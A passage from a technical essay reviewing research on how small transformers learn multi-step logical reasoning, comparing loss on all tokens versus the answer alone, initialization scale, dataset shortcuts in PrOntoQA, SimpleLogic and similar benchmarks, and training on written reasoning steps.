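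The addition experiment bears more directly on rules and exceptions. Lin and colleagues removed from the training set every sum in which both numbers lay between 400 and 600. They then put back 1,000 or 2,000 of those sums with answers that were wrong by 50 (for example, 450 + 500 = 900), so every training example in that region was wrong. They tested the models on the region's remaining sums, with correct answers. Models trained with either method learned addition easily when there were no wrong sums. When there were, all-token training led to a higher peak accuracy and a later decline, while models given answer-only training memorised the wrong sums sooner. Slower learning alone could explain the delay, but it less easily explains the higher peak. These problems also contained random tokens and randomly chosen numbers, so, as with the anchor function, a model could gain little by copying.

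### Starting weights can do the same job

Scoring every token isn't the only way to make a model compose. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning*, had already trained transformers on the anchor task with the loss on the answer alone. They varied the size of the random starting weights, which they drew from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation

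d^(−γ)

where *d* is the number of inputs to a layer. A larger γ means smaller weights. With 400 inputs, γ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.05, and γ = 0.8 gives about 0.008. Two-layer models with γ = 0.5 copied the exception, and those with γ = 0.8 composed C and D.

Their explanation is that a model with small initial weights begins as a very simple function and becomes only as complex as it must to fit the data. The simplest solution is then to learn four operations and one exception. Models with larger initial weights learned ten separate mappings, one for each pair of letters regardless of order. With still larger weights and more layers, models memorised individual examples and did badly even on familiar pairs. Within limits, a higher learning rate and stronger weight decay also made models more likely to compose the operations.

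So answer-only training can find the composing solution. Lin and colleagues, several of whom also wrote this earlier paper, chose a starting scale at which they expected answer-only training to miss that solution. Their comparison shows that all-token training can make up for an unfavourable start, but it doesn't show that reasoning requires all-token training.

Training on every token does not guarantee generalisation either. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on PrOntoQA with next-token prediction, which scores every token, in two configurations. The first used γ = 0.5 and weak weight decay. The second used γ = 0.7, which makes the starting weights smaller, and weight decay ten times as strong. With the same amount of data, the second model learned faster and generalised better. The first memorised when it had little data and generalised well only when it had more. The comparison can't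 separate the effects of starting weights and weight decay because both changed together.

For their PrOntoQA runs, Lin and colleagues drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a layer with 768 inputs, that corresponds to a γ of about 0.59, between those two settings. They report no answer-only run on PrOntoQA with smaller initial weights. Such a run would take little compute, and if it closed the gap with all-token training, the choice of loss would look much less important.

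### The other tokens as a second source of supervision

PrOntoQA has a good deal to copy, unlike the anchor task, which has almost nothing. Lin and colleagues don't consider that some of what they call noise might be useful practice, so this second account rests mostly on inference from the text of the problems and from related work.

A true-or-false answer carries at most one bit of information, so 500,000 training examples supply at most 500,000 bits, or 62.5 kilobytes. GPT-2 has 125 million parameters, or 250 for each bit. Many functions fit that data, including many that rely on surface cues. When the model answers wrongly, the label doesn't indicate which premise it should have used.

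A model can learn more from the question, because it can look back at the premises to predict it. In the twenty-five-sentence Fae problem, a model that assigns equal probability to the eleven adjectives has a loss of log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, on the one in the question. A model that looks for the repeated adjective has almost no loss there. This simple lookup therefore reduces the loss by about 3.5 bits per problem, compared with one bit for getting the answer right. The lookup is also part of the inference, because it finds the two premises about being fast.

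Even the premises are partly predictable. In 21 of the 25, the subject is a name or category that an earlier premise mentioned. For example, "Each bompus is a felpus" comes shortly before "Felpuses are not fast". A model can't predict exactly which category will come next, but it can do much better than chance by keeping track of those that have appeared. Copying a noun from the end of one sentence to the start of another is close to what a hop requires. The same operation works for any noun, so practice at it might help explain why the benefit of all-token training extended to new words.

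Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, supply a possible mechanism. They show that in a simplified model with very small starting weights, the embedding *w*ₛ of a token *s* at first changes according to

dwₛ/dt = rₛ (Pₛ − 1/V) M

Here *r*ₛ is the token's share of the data, *P*ₛ is the distribution of the labels in examples that contain it, *V* is the size of the vocabulary (the formula subtracts 1/*V* from every entry of *P*ₛ), and *M* is a product of later weight matrices. If two tokens occur with the same mix of labels, they have the same *P*ₛ, so training pushes their embeddings in the same direction and the model has trouble telling them apart.

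In answer-only training on PrOntoQA, the only labels are True and False, and nearly every word occurs with each about half the time. By this formula, the embeddings of felpus and timpus should therefore move together at first. In all-token training, the labels also include the later words of the problem, and a text that mentions felpuses is likely to mention them again. The two nouns then have different label distributions, so their embeddings should separate early. Applying the formula to these two losses is an inference, though Yao and colleagues expect their result to extend to next-token prediction.

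Yao and colleagues compared two tasks that both required pure memorisation. The model learned faster when the range of possible labels depended on the token, so distinctive labels can speed up learning even when there is no rule to discover. They also trained GPT-2 on a mixture of simple children's stories and PrOntoQA problems with written reasoning steps. Early in training, the average cosine similarity between embeddings was 0.123 for the PrOntoQA words and 0.531 for the story words (1 would mean that they all pointed the same way). The loss on PrOntoQA also fell much faster. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards reasoning, but PrOntoQA is also far more repetitive than the stories, which could produce the same result.

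### Evidence that cuts across both accounts

Two findings from Lin and colleagues fit either explanation. First, answer-only training reached 100% after an initial phase on the premises and questions. That phase could have moved the weights to a flatter region or taught the model to look words up. Second, the published GPT-2 learned faster with answer-only training, but it had presumably already gained both benefits. The findings do show that the model doesn't need the extra targets while it learns to answer. This counts against the simplest form of the noise account, in which constant jitter keeps the model away from shortcuts.

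In early experiments on propositional logic, Lazić and colleagues found that models trained to predict the randomly generated questions as well as the solutions performed worse and made up more of their reasoning steps. The team therefore computed the loss only on the reasoning and the answer in the main experiments. They mention the early result in a footnote and give no figures for it.

Random targets didn't help here, as they should have if they were good for reasoning in general. Two differences from PrOntoQA could explain this. Lazić and colleagues generated new problems throughout training, so their models had no fixed set of examples to memorise and there was little overfitting for noise to prevent. Their training text also included written reasoning steps, which already gave the models many informative targets per problem. The supervision account fits the result slightly better, because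 the questions had less to add. The invented steps may appear because a model trained to write random premises keeps writing them when it should be reasoning.

The calculation above assumes that the random words differ each time, so their effects cancel. Zhang and Chen instead trained on the same 20,000 sentences 3,000 times. In a fixed set, the relation that follows "Ann's sister's" depends partly on which sentences the set happens to contain, and a model can memorise these chance patterns. When Zhang and Chen changed the targets to remove the patterns' influence, average peak accuracy on unfamiliar combinations rose from 78% to 93%. Accuracy still declined after the peak, so memorising chance patterns accounts for only some of the harm.

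Experiments on ordinary text suggest that the amount of data matters too. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a larger GPT-2 on nine billion tokens of web text after replacing about a tenth of the words. In one condition, the model read the original text and the replacements served only as targets. Its predictions on clean text got worse, and random words did more damage than plausible wrong ones. By contrast, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that random replacement helped models that pass over a small dataset many times. After 28 passes, replacing 15% of tokens gave a validation loss of 3.841, compared with 3.910 for blanking out the same share. Noise thus seems most useful where a model would otherwise overfit, as it did with answer-only training on the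 reversed PrOntoQA problems. Both papers measure how well models predict ordinary text, but neither tests whether the models learn a rule.

### Loss on the prompt in fine-tuning

Developers face the same choice when they fine-tune a language model on instructions and responses. They usually compute the loss only on the response. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposed including the instruction, and Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tried weighting the prompt's loss between 0 and 1. For training data with short responses, they found that a prompt weight between 0.01 and 0.5 worked best on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, and a weight near 1 was better for long answers.

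The largest of these comparisons is *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, by Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned five models on three datasets, using 35 combinations of prompt weight and response weight. Averaged over five benchmarks, the usual practice (0 on the prompt, 1 on the response) was not the best combination for any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. Full weight on both was best for one pairing. The best combination usually had a low-to-moderate prompt weight, and it beat the usual practice by 6.55% on average.

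This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If all 35 combinations were equally good and chance picked the winner, any given one would have about a 65% chance of never coming first in the 15 pairings. Picking the best of 35 after seeing the benchmark scores also inflates the average gain. The best prompt weight varied by benchmark, averaging 0.48 on a test of following instructions but only 0.17 on BIG-Bench Hard, the benchmark with the most emphasis on multi-step reasoning. If prompt tokens were especially good for reasoning, one would expect a higher weight on BIG-Bench Hard.

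Smaller comparisons slightly favor scoring the prompt. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), leaving the prompt out of the loss lowered the average score from 39.4 to 38.7, and the average excluding English and French from 31.8 to 29.7. *Noise Your Prompt* (2026) reports similar or worse results from a response-only loss on Sudoku, though with diffusion language models, which refine a whole text at once instead of predicting it from left to right.

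Chatterjee and colleagues note that, in earlier work, giving prompt tokens full weight in the loss helped only when prompts were long and responses short, or when there were few training examples. PrOntoQA, with its one-word answers, is an extreme case of short responses. This makes the advantage of all-token training there less surprising, but the cause is still unclear, because short responses both provide little supervision and are easy to overfit. Most of the earlier work also starts from pretrained models, for which Lin and colleagues themselves recommend answer-only training.

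### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The obvious test is to replace the predictable words of the question with random ones and see whether the benefit survives. Doing this in the text itself would ruin the problem, since a question about an adjective that no premise mentions has no answer. The method of Yuan and colleagues avoids this by separating the text that a model reads, *c*, from the words that it has to predict, *y*:

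L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

In ordinary training, *c* and *y* are the same. Here, the model would always read the true question, "Fae is fast", but in one condition the targets for "Fae" and "fast" would be a random name and a random adjective, redrawn each time the problem appeared. The predictions for accuracy on new words, compared with answer-only training, are as follows.

| Loss on the answer plus … | If noise explains the benefit | If extra supervision explains it |
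|---|---|---|
| the true name and adjective | little gain | gain |
| a random name and adjective | gain | no gain |
| random words placed before the problem | gain | no gain |

The last condition puts random words in front of the problem, much as Lin and colleagues put random tokens around their sums. This adds noise while avoiding random targets in the question, which might train the model not to copy and so hide any benefit from the noise.

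The answer would need the same weight in the loss in every condition, because averaging the loss over more words would shrink the answer's share of the gradient. Each condition would also need a score on familiar words for comparison, and several random seeds because Zhang and Chen's runs varied so much. One-hop problems would be enough to start with, and a model of this size takes little compute to train. Further runs could keep the random targets fixed from one pass to the next, which would show when the model begins to memorise them.

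## Shortcuts that score well without the rule

Lin and colleagues report accuracies of about 70% and nearly 100% on new words. These scores alone don't show which training method led to the rule, because a model can reach any accuracy up to 100% by using a cue, without learning the rule. Several datasets similar to PrOntoQA contain unintended cues.

### What an accuracy of 70% can mean

Suppose a model applies the rule to a share *q* of true-or-false questions and guesses on the rest. Half of its guesses are right, so its accuracy is

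a = q + (1 − q)/2

which gives q = 2a − 1. An accuracy of 70% then means that the model applies the rule to 40% of the questions, and 80% means that it applies the rule to 60%.

This calculation treats everything except the rule as a coin toss. A model that never applies the rule, but follows a cue that is right 70% of the time, also scores 70%, with *q* = 0. More generally, if a model falls back on a cue with accuracy *c*,

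a = q + (1 − q)c

and one score can't determine both *q* and *c*. For example, 80% is consistent with *q* = 0.6 and pure guessing, with *q* = 1/3 and a cue that is right 70% of the time, or with an 80% cue and no rule at all.

The errors are more informative than the total. A researcher who suspects a particular cue can sort the test questions by whether that cue gives the right answer. Here are two models that both score 70%:

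| Model | Accuracy where the cue is right (70% of questions) | Accuracy where the cue misleads (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule to 40% of questions, guesses on the rest | 70% | 70% |
| Follows the cue every time | 100% | 0% |

If a model applies the rule to a fraction *q* of questions and follows the cue on the rest, its accuracy on the misleading questions is *q*, as long as it applies the rule as often to these questions as to the others. Measuring *q* this way requires someone to have thought of the cue first.

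A model that always gives the same answer can also score like one that reasons but struggles with long proofs. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports that, without rebalancing, a model that always answered "Unknown" on one benchmark would score 66% at depth 0 and 4% at depth 5.

With 5,000 test questions, the standard error of a 70% score is

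√(0.7 × 0.3 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0065

or 0.65 percentage points. Differences between training runs matter more. Suppose answer-only training led to the rule in half of all runs and to a 70% cue in the other half. A single run would then show either 100% or 70%, and a million more test questions would not reveal the other outcome.

Real results vary by more than 0.65 points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer six-step PrOntoQA questions immediately and got 87.9%, compared with 93.8% in the experiment they were replicating. Small test sets or differences in setup could explain part of that gap. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained five kinds of small transformer on a related task and found the one that answered directly was more sensitive to the random seed than the others.

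### When "not" gives away the answer

PARARULE Plus, the dataset of rules about people and animals that Lin and colleagues also used, shows how bad the shortcut problem can get. In one example, the bear is fierce and awful. Under the rules, anything fierce and awful is obese, anything obese is strong, and all strong animals are heavy. The statement to evaluate is "The bear is not heavy", and the correct answer is False.

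A model could find the answer without reading any of the rules. Lin and colleagues noticed that the answer was True for every question of the form "A is B?" and False for every question of the form "A is not B?" Both all-token and answer-only training easily reached 100% on the original data, which is consistent with *q* = 0.

This pattern came from how the dataset's creators chose the questions, and the logic doesn't require it. As *PrologMCP* (2026) explains, a negated question in PARARULE Plus is true if the facts and rules don't establish the positive statement. "The bear is not heavy" would therefore be true if the premises implied nothing about the bear. Lin and colleagues rewrote some of the rules and added four new ones so that the form of a question no longer determined its answer, and then repeated their experiments.

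New vocabulary would not have exposed this cue, because the question would still contain "not".

### SimpleLogic: perfect scores that don't transfer

A cue that consists of one word is easy to remove once somebody notices it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied cues that are much harder to remove. Their problems, which they call SimpleLogic, look like this:

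> Alice is smart. Alice is cautious. If smart and cautious, sad. If sad, evil. Query: Alice is evil.

The label is True if the rules lead from the facts to the query, as they do here, and False otherwise. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a fixed list of 150, and the adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules. A problem has up to four times as many rules as adjectives and takes up to six steps.

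The model was BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. Its training was answer-only, though from pretrained weights, because it takes the whole problem as input and outputs only a label.

Zhang, Li and colleagues first showed that BERT can solve the task. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer does one round of inference, marking every adjective that the rules now establish. They proved that a BERT with *n* layers can solve every problem of up to *n* − 2 steps this way. Their twelve-layer version solved all problems of up to ten steps, so if a trained BERT fails on these problems, its architecture isn't the cause.

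They generated training problems in two ways. In rule-priority sampling, they picked facts and rules at random and then worked out which adjectives followed. In label-priority sampling, they first chose which adjectives were true and then picked rules consistent with those choices. Both methods can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, but with different frequencies. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent by number of proof steps.

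| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The right answer to a problem doesn't depend on how the problem was generated, so a model that had learned to chain rules should do about equally well on both kinds. BERT did well only on the kind it had trained on. Training on a mixture of the two didn't fix this. BERT then scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2% on a variant of label-priority sampling that tends to allow more alternative proofs.

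Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, replicated the pattern. Their BERT model, trained on label-priority problems, scored 98.6% on other label-priority problems and 75.0% on rule-priority problems. They also noticed that deeper problems in the data are more often False. This may explain the last row of the table, where accuracy rises from 53.0% to 69.2% as the proofs get longer. A model that was following the proofs would be unlikely to do better on longer ones.

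One of the cues is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more adjectives provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer True. Among rule-priority problems, 49.9% of those with 38 rules were True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang, Li and colleagues built a dataset in which the number of rules did not help predict the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. The original model scored only 88.3% on six-step problems from this dataset, so it had been using the number of rules. A model trained on the new dataset scored 68.1% on six-step label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model.

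Removing this one cue required generating ten times as many problems and throwing most of them away. Removing several together is far more expensive. For example, 99.1% of rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and an average rule length in a certain narrow range are True. To make half of that group False without shrinking it, one would have to generate

0.5 / 0.009 ≈ 56

times as many problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove every such cue, since there are countless others and some may be too complex for people to identify.

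Their argument is convincing for SimpleLogic but applies less to PrOntoQA. In SimpleLogic, False means that no proof exists, so anything that makes a proof more likely also predicts True. In PrOntoQA, the premises always settle the question, and the question is either the conclusion or its negation with equal probability. This means no feature of the premises alone, such as their number or length, can predict the answer, so a cue has to relate the question to the premises.

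In SimpleLogic, counting rules works equally well with unfamiliar adjectives, so a model could pass an out-of-vocabulary test and still depend on that count.

### Premises in order and out of order

The order of the premises can also make a task easier than it looks. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, who are a different team from the one behind the PrOntoQA comparison, trained GPT-2 from scratch on chains of arithmetic such as

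> a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. What is c?

The answer is 9, and the model had to give it without writing down *a* or *b*. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so there were 23 possible answers and a random guess was right about 4% of the time. Training problems had up to five steps.

In early experiments, each training template appeared with only one set of letters as variable names, and the model struggled with the same templates when the letters changed. Using two sets of letters per template was enough to fix this.

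When the premises always came in the order of the calculation, the model reached 100% on problems of up to five steps. It also scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step problems, both longer than any it had trained on. When Lin, Xie and colleagues shuffled the premises in training, accuracy fell sharply with length (in percent):

| Order of premises in the test | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
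|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 100 | 87 | 57 | 43 | 23 |
| Reversed | 100 | 81 | 51 | 38 | 19 |
| Random | 100 | 83 | 53 | 37 | 23 |

With 23 possible answers, the guessing formula becomes a = q + (1 − q)/23, so 43% accuracy on five-step problems gives a *q* of about 0.4. The errors suggest that the model is doing something other than calculating properly on two problems in five and guessing on the others.

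In the example above, a model can ignore the variables and simply add up the numbers with the signs printed in front of them: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This works in any order, which would explain why the rows of the table are so similar. It stops working when a problem subtracts a variable. If the second premise were b = 3 − a, the correct sum would be 4 + 3 − 6 − 2, and the 6 and the 2 would need the opposite signs from the printed ones. Lin, Xie and colleagues therefore sorted the problems by how many variables they subtract. These are the results (in percent, with 100 problems per cell) for premises in order:

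| Length of problem | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 100 | 83 | 35 | – | – |
| 4 steps | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | – |
| 5 steps | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

On five-step problems, the model is nearly always right when adding the printed numbers gives the answer, but it performs at chance when the problem requires subtracting one variable from another. Its overall accuracy of 43% mostly reflects how many test problems this shortcut could solve.

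The model trained on ordered premises passed the same test, with only slight variation even on seven-step problems. But its task was easier because, as Lin, Xie and colleagues point out, the variable in each step always comes from the step before. The model can keep a running result and apply the next operation without ever finding the premise that defines the variable. Success on longer chains therefore doesn't show that a model can look up the premise it needs.

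They also tried larger models and more data and concluded that neither fixes the underlying flaw, though their results leave some room for doubt. A larger GPT-2 that started from pretrained weights scored 5% on ordered five-step problems that subtracted all four variables. Doubling the training templates raised this to 25%, and using 500,000 five-step templates raised it to 47%. The model relied less on the shortcut as the data grew, and it's unclear how far that trend would continue.

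PrOntoQA problems are ordered too. The twenty-five-sentence Fae problem runs upward from gwompuses through chorpuses, gerpuses and bompuses to felpuses, so the next link in a chain is usually a few sentences later. A model trained on two-hop problems in this format could learn to look in nearby sentences for the next link, and would need shuffled premises to unlearn this shortcut.

How accuracy changes with problem length doesn't reliably reveal a shortcut. In the arithmetic task, the shortcut made accuracy fall steeply as problems got longer. But *Steamroller Problems* (2024) reports that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did about equally well on PrOntoQA problems of different lengths when there were no distractors, and attributes this to a shortcut that avoids the reasoning.

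### Audits of PrOntoQA and ProsQA

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that choosing the most-mentioned category at every fork leads to the right property in all the six-step PrOntoQA problems they used. In one problem, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus, and only the vumpus branch leads to the property in the question. The prompt mentions vumpuses more often than lorpuses, so this shortcut picks the vumpus branch.

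The same method works on the long Fae problem. Fae is a felpus and a kerpus, and the text mentions felpuses five times and kerpuses three times. A model that uses this cue still has to follow links from one category to the next, which is part of what the rule requires. But it doesn't have to search, because it never goes down the wrong branch. Dilgren and Wiegreffe didn't test whether any model uses this method.

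Cheng and Zhang did test for reliance on a cue, in an extended version of ProsQA, the dataset of two-option questions. They meant to generate problems without surface cues, but their generator inherited one from ProsQA. The correct option, say "blicket", tends to appear in fewer premises of the form "every … is a blicket" than the wrong option does.

To see which models used this cue, they built pairs of problems with the same proof and answer. They redirected one or two irrelevant premises to the correct option in one problem of each pair and to the wrong option in the other. The change strongly affected the accuracy of the model that answered directly, though it had no bearing on the logic. This is the best evidence so far that a transformer trained on this family of problems uses such a cue. It comes from a four-layer model answering a two-option question, so it doesn't show that GPT-2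 does the same on PrOntoQA.

A model can also score well on ProsQA without the step-by-step search its designers intended. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, studied a GPT-2 fine-tuned to process a series of internal vectors between the question and the answer. It scored 99.0% both with and without those extra steps. They call this a shortcut, meaning that the model finds the answer in a single pass. It could do so by applying the rule within its layers or by using a cue in the text.

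### What the distractor leaves in the Fae problem

The distractor sentence about fast timpuses removes one cue from the Fae problem. Several others remain, and new vocabulary would expose only one of the cues below.

| Possible shortcut | Does the distractor remove it? | Would new words expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the only premise about being fast and check it for "not" | Yes | No |
| Answer False whenever the question mentions "fast" | No, but balanced training data would | Yes |
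| Answer according to whether the question contains "not" | No, but balanced questions would | No |
| Ignore the category that occurs only once (timpus) | No, the distractor creates this cue | No |
| At a fork, choose the category with the most mentions (felpus over kerpus) | No | No |
| Look for the next link a few sentences further on | No, but shuffled premises would | No |

The cue based on the category that occurs only once matters most for comparing the training methods. If the data follow Saparov and He's description, a model that always used this cue would score 100% with both familiar and new words. The cue could therefore explain the near-perfect score from all-token training, which Lin and colleagues present as evidence of the rule, but it can't by itself explain the 70% from answer-only training.

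Their two-hop result counts against this explanation. Ignoring the category that occurs only once works equally well on one-hop and two-hop problems, but the model given all-token training struggled with new words on the two-hop ones. It evidently hadn't learned a form of the cue that carried over to new words. However, the one-hop result came from a separate experiment on different data, so the one-hop model may have learned a different method.

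A few extra sentences would settle the matter:

> Fae is a felpus. Felpuses are not fast. Each timpus is fast. Timpuses are loud. Every timpus is a wumpus. True or false: Fae is fast.

Now timpus occurs three times and felpus twice. The right answer is still False, but a model that favours the more frequent category would answer True. Lin and colleagues could run their trained models on a few thousand problems like this, with both familiar and new words. If a model mixes the rule with this cue, its accuracy on these problems would directly estimate *q*.

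## Training on written reasoning steps

In step-by-step training, the model trains on text that contains the intermediate reasoning, or chain of thought, before the answer. This restores the proofs that Lin and colleagues left out of their PrOntoQA problems.

### From one hard prediction to several easy ones

Take the two-hop version of the Fae problem:

> Fae is a bompus. Each bompus is a felpus. Felpuses are not fast. Each timpus is fast. True or false: Fae is fast.

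Without steps, the next word in the training text is "False", and the model has to make both hops before it writes anything. With steps, the text continues:

> Fae is a felpus. Fae is not fast. False.

Let *q* be the premises and the question. Training then maximises

log p(steps, answer | q) = log p(steps | q) + log p(answer | steps, q)

and for this problem the right-hand side breaks down further into

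log p(Fae is a felpus | q)
+ log p(Fae is not fast | q, Fae is a felpus)
+ log p(False | q, Fae is a felpus, Fae is not fast)

The first term scores one hop from the premises. The second also scores one hop, because the fact it starts from is now in the text. The third only requires comparing "not fast" with the question. Answer-only training scores p(False | q) as a whole, so a model gets the same credit for reaching "False" through two correct hops, a cue or two mistakes that cancel out.

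This objective doesn't score the premises or the question, so it differs from all-token training. The words it adds are also more predictable than the premises. A model can only guess the premise "Fae is a bompus", but the added step "Fae is a felpus" follows from what it has read. If written steps help, that shows informative targets are useful but leaves open whether random ones help too.

Training on written steps may also help because the model then writes out the steps when it answers a new question and reads them back, so each hop gets its own pass through the layers. However, errors accumulate. A model that gets each line right 95% of the time completes a five-line proof without a mistake only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

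### Combining facts from memory

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) measured how writing out reasoning steps affects models trained from scratch. They built an artificial world of 1,000 entities. For each task, they trained one copy of a 12-layer GPT-2-style model to give only the answer and another to write the steps first.

There were four tasks. Composition follows a chain of relations, as in "the city where Alice's employer has its headquarters". Comparison picks the entity with the highest or lowest value of some attribute, such as height, and sorting puts several entities in order. Intersection finds the one entity that meets several conditions. Training included multi-step questions about 90% of the entities, and the test asked the same kinds of question about the other 10%. These are the accuracies on the test entities:

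| Task | Answer only | With written steps | Accuracy of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, three entities | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Sorting, three entities | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Sorting, four entities | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Composition, two relations | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intersection, two conditions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Intersection, three conditions | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

On questions about the other 90% of entities, every model scored 1.00.

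This is not an out-of-vocabulary test, because the held-out entities occurred in training. The models learned every individual fact about all 1,000 of them, but training included no questions that combined those facts. Each entity was one token with a fitted embedding that the model had been trained to use.

The most striking result is on composition, where the score rose from 0.00 with answer-only training to 1.00 with written steps. The answer-only score agrees with Zhang and Chen's results for a standard transformer. Writing the step has much the same effect as their remedy of feeding the intermediate entity back in as a token. Once "Acme" is in the text as Alice's employer, finding its headquarters is like recalling any single fact from training. We shouldn't expect such a large gain on the Fae problem, because PrOntoQA supplies its facts in the prompt and Lin and colleagues' answer-only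 model got about 80% of two-hop questions right.

Pengmei and colleagues give partial credit on the sorting task for each entity in the right position. A model that listed the three entities in random order would average 0.33. The answer-only model scored 0.18, so it probably often named entities that the question didn't mention.

Intersection tasks show a limit of training on written steps. The steps list every entity that meets each condition, and the answer is the entity that appears on all the lists. With 1,000 entities and 51 possible values, each list has about twenty names. In one layout, where the model went straight from the lists to the answer, its lists were perfect but only 1% of its answers were right. Adding a step that identified the shared entity barely helped, because the model couldn't do that step either. Written steps make a task easier only if the model can learn each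 one. The model could learn a hop, but it apparently couldn't learn to find the common member of several lists, at least for this model and amount of data.

Written steps also speed up learning. When the three-way comparison was run with less training data, the model trained with written steps reached half of its final accuracy after about 16,000 updates, while the answer-only model took about 120,000. The curves fitted to their accuracy level off at 0.94 and 0.60, respectively.

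### Right answers with wrong steps

Pengmei and colleagues also compared how often the answer was right with how often both the answer and all the steps were right. The gap was close to zero early in training, when the model could do neither. It grew as the model began to give correct answers after incorrect steps, then shrank. The gap peaked higher on harder tasks. They conclude that the model finds a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow the steps, and warn against treating the written steps as an explanation of how the model got its answer.

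The warning is sensible, but the gap could have explanations other than the shortcut. Suppose the heights of Alice, Bob and Chloe are 12, 18 and 9. If the model writes 17 for Bob, its steps are wrong, but Bob is still the tallest. A model that relied entirely on its written steps but had slightly faulty memory would show the same gap. With three entities, guessing also gives the right answer a third of the time. Testing whether the answer depends on the steps would require changing the written heights and seeing whether the answer changes with them.

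Luck matters even more for true-or-false questions. A model could write "Fae is a timpus. Fae is fast." and still finish with "False", or reach the right answer to another problem through two wrong steps. Final-answer accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases from a valid proof, so Saparov and He's step-by-step grading is useful.

### Chains that are too long to learn without steps

Two-hop chains are short enough that answer-only training has some success. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study what happens as chains get longer. They treat combining syllogisms as finding a path. "Each felpus is a bompus" is an arrow from felpus to bompus, and the task is to determine whether the arrows lead from one name to another.

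When they drew 24 random arrows among 24 names, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 updates. Their evidence suggests that it mostly used a cue, since a name with many arrows is more likely to be connected to any other name. They therefore designed a task without that cue. The arrows form either one ring of 2*n* names or two separate rings of *n*. With *n* = 3, the two-ring version might read:

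> Each felpus is a bompus. Each bompus is a timpus. Each timpus is a felpus. Each wumpus is a dumpus. Each dumpus is a lorpus. Each lorpus is a wumpus. Is each felpus a wumpus?

The premises don't lead from felpus to wumpus. If each timpus were a wumpus and each lorpus a felpus, the premises would form one ring of six and the answer would be yes. Every name occurs twice in the premises of both versions, so counting names doesn't tell the versions apart. Looking at any two of the six premises doesn't either, because any *n* − 1 premises (here *n* = 3) have the same distribution in both versions.

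Abbe and colleagues turn this into a general measure, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that carry usable information about the answer when the model also knows how often each token occurs in the text. In symbols, it is the size of the smallest set of positions *S* for which

I(X[S], counts; Y) ≥ 1/nᶜ

where *X*[*S*] is the text at those positions, *Y* is the answer, *I* is mutual information, *n* is the length of the input and *c* is a constant. For the ring task it is at least the number of names in a small ring, so it grows with the chain.

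They conjectured that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if this number stays constant as problems get longer. They proved the negative half for a variant with three rings, under technical assumptions about the model and its training. In experiments, a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 updates once *n* reached 7. For models with 25 and 85 million parameters, the training needed also rose rapidly as *n* grew.

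Giving the model space to write reasoning steps doesn't remove the barrier if it is never trained on what to write there, and the proof extends to that case. Training it on the path itself, one name after another, does work. Predicting the next name then depends on only about three tokens, however long the path is, and the model learned the task easily.

But the model did not learn to follow paths of every length. In a test with 24 names, Abbe and colleagues trained a model on six-step paths and tested it on twelve-step paths. It was perfectly accurate on the short paths but failed on the long ones, even though it had every hop it needed. Its method still depended on the number of steps.

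Their solution is an inductive scratchpad. The model produces each new step from only the question and the latest step, and the positions are renumbered so that every step looks like the first. In the Fae problem, after writing "Fae is a felpus", the model's input would be only that line and the original problem, with nothing to show whether this was the second hop or the tenth. With the same six-step training, the model could then handle twelve steps. In tests of addition, models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could handle 18, and a less natural input format extended the range from 4 digits to 26.

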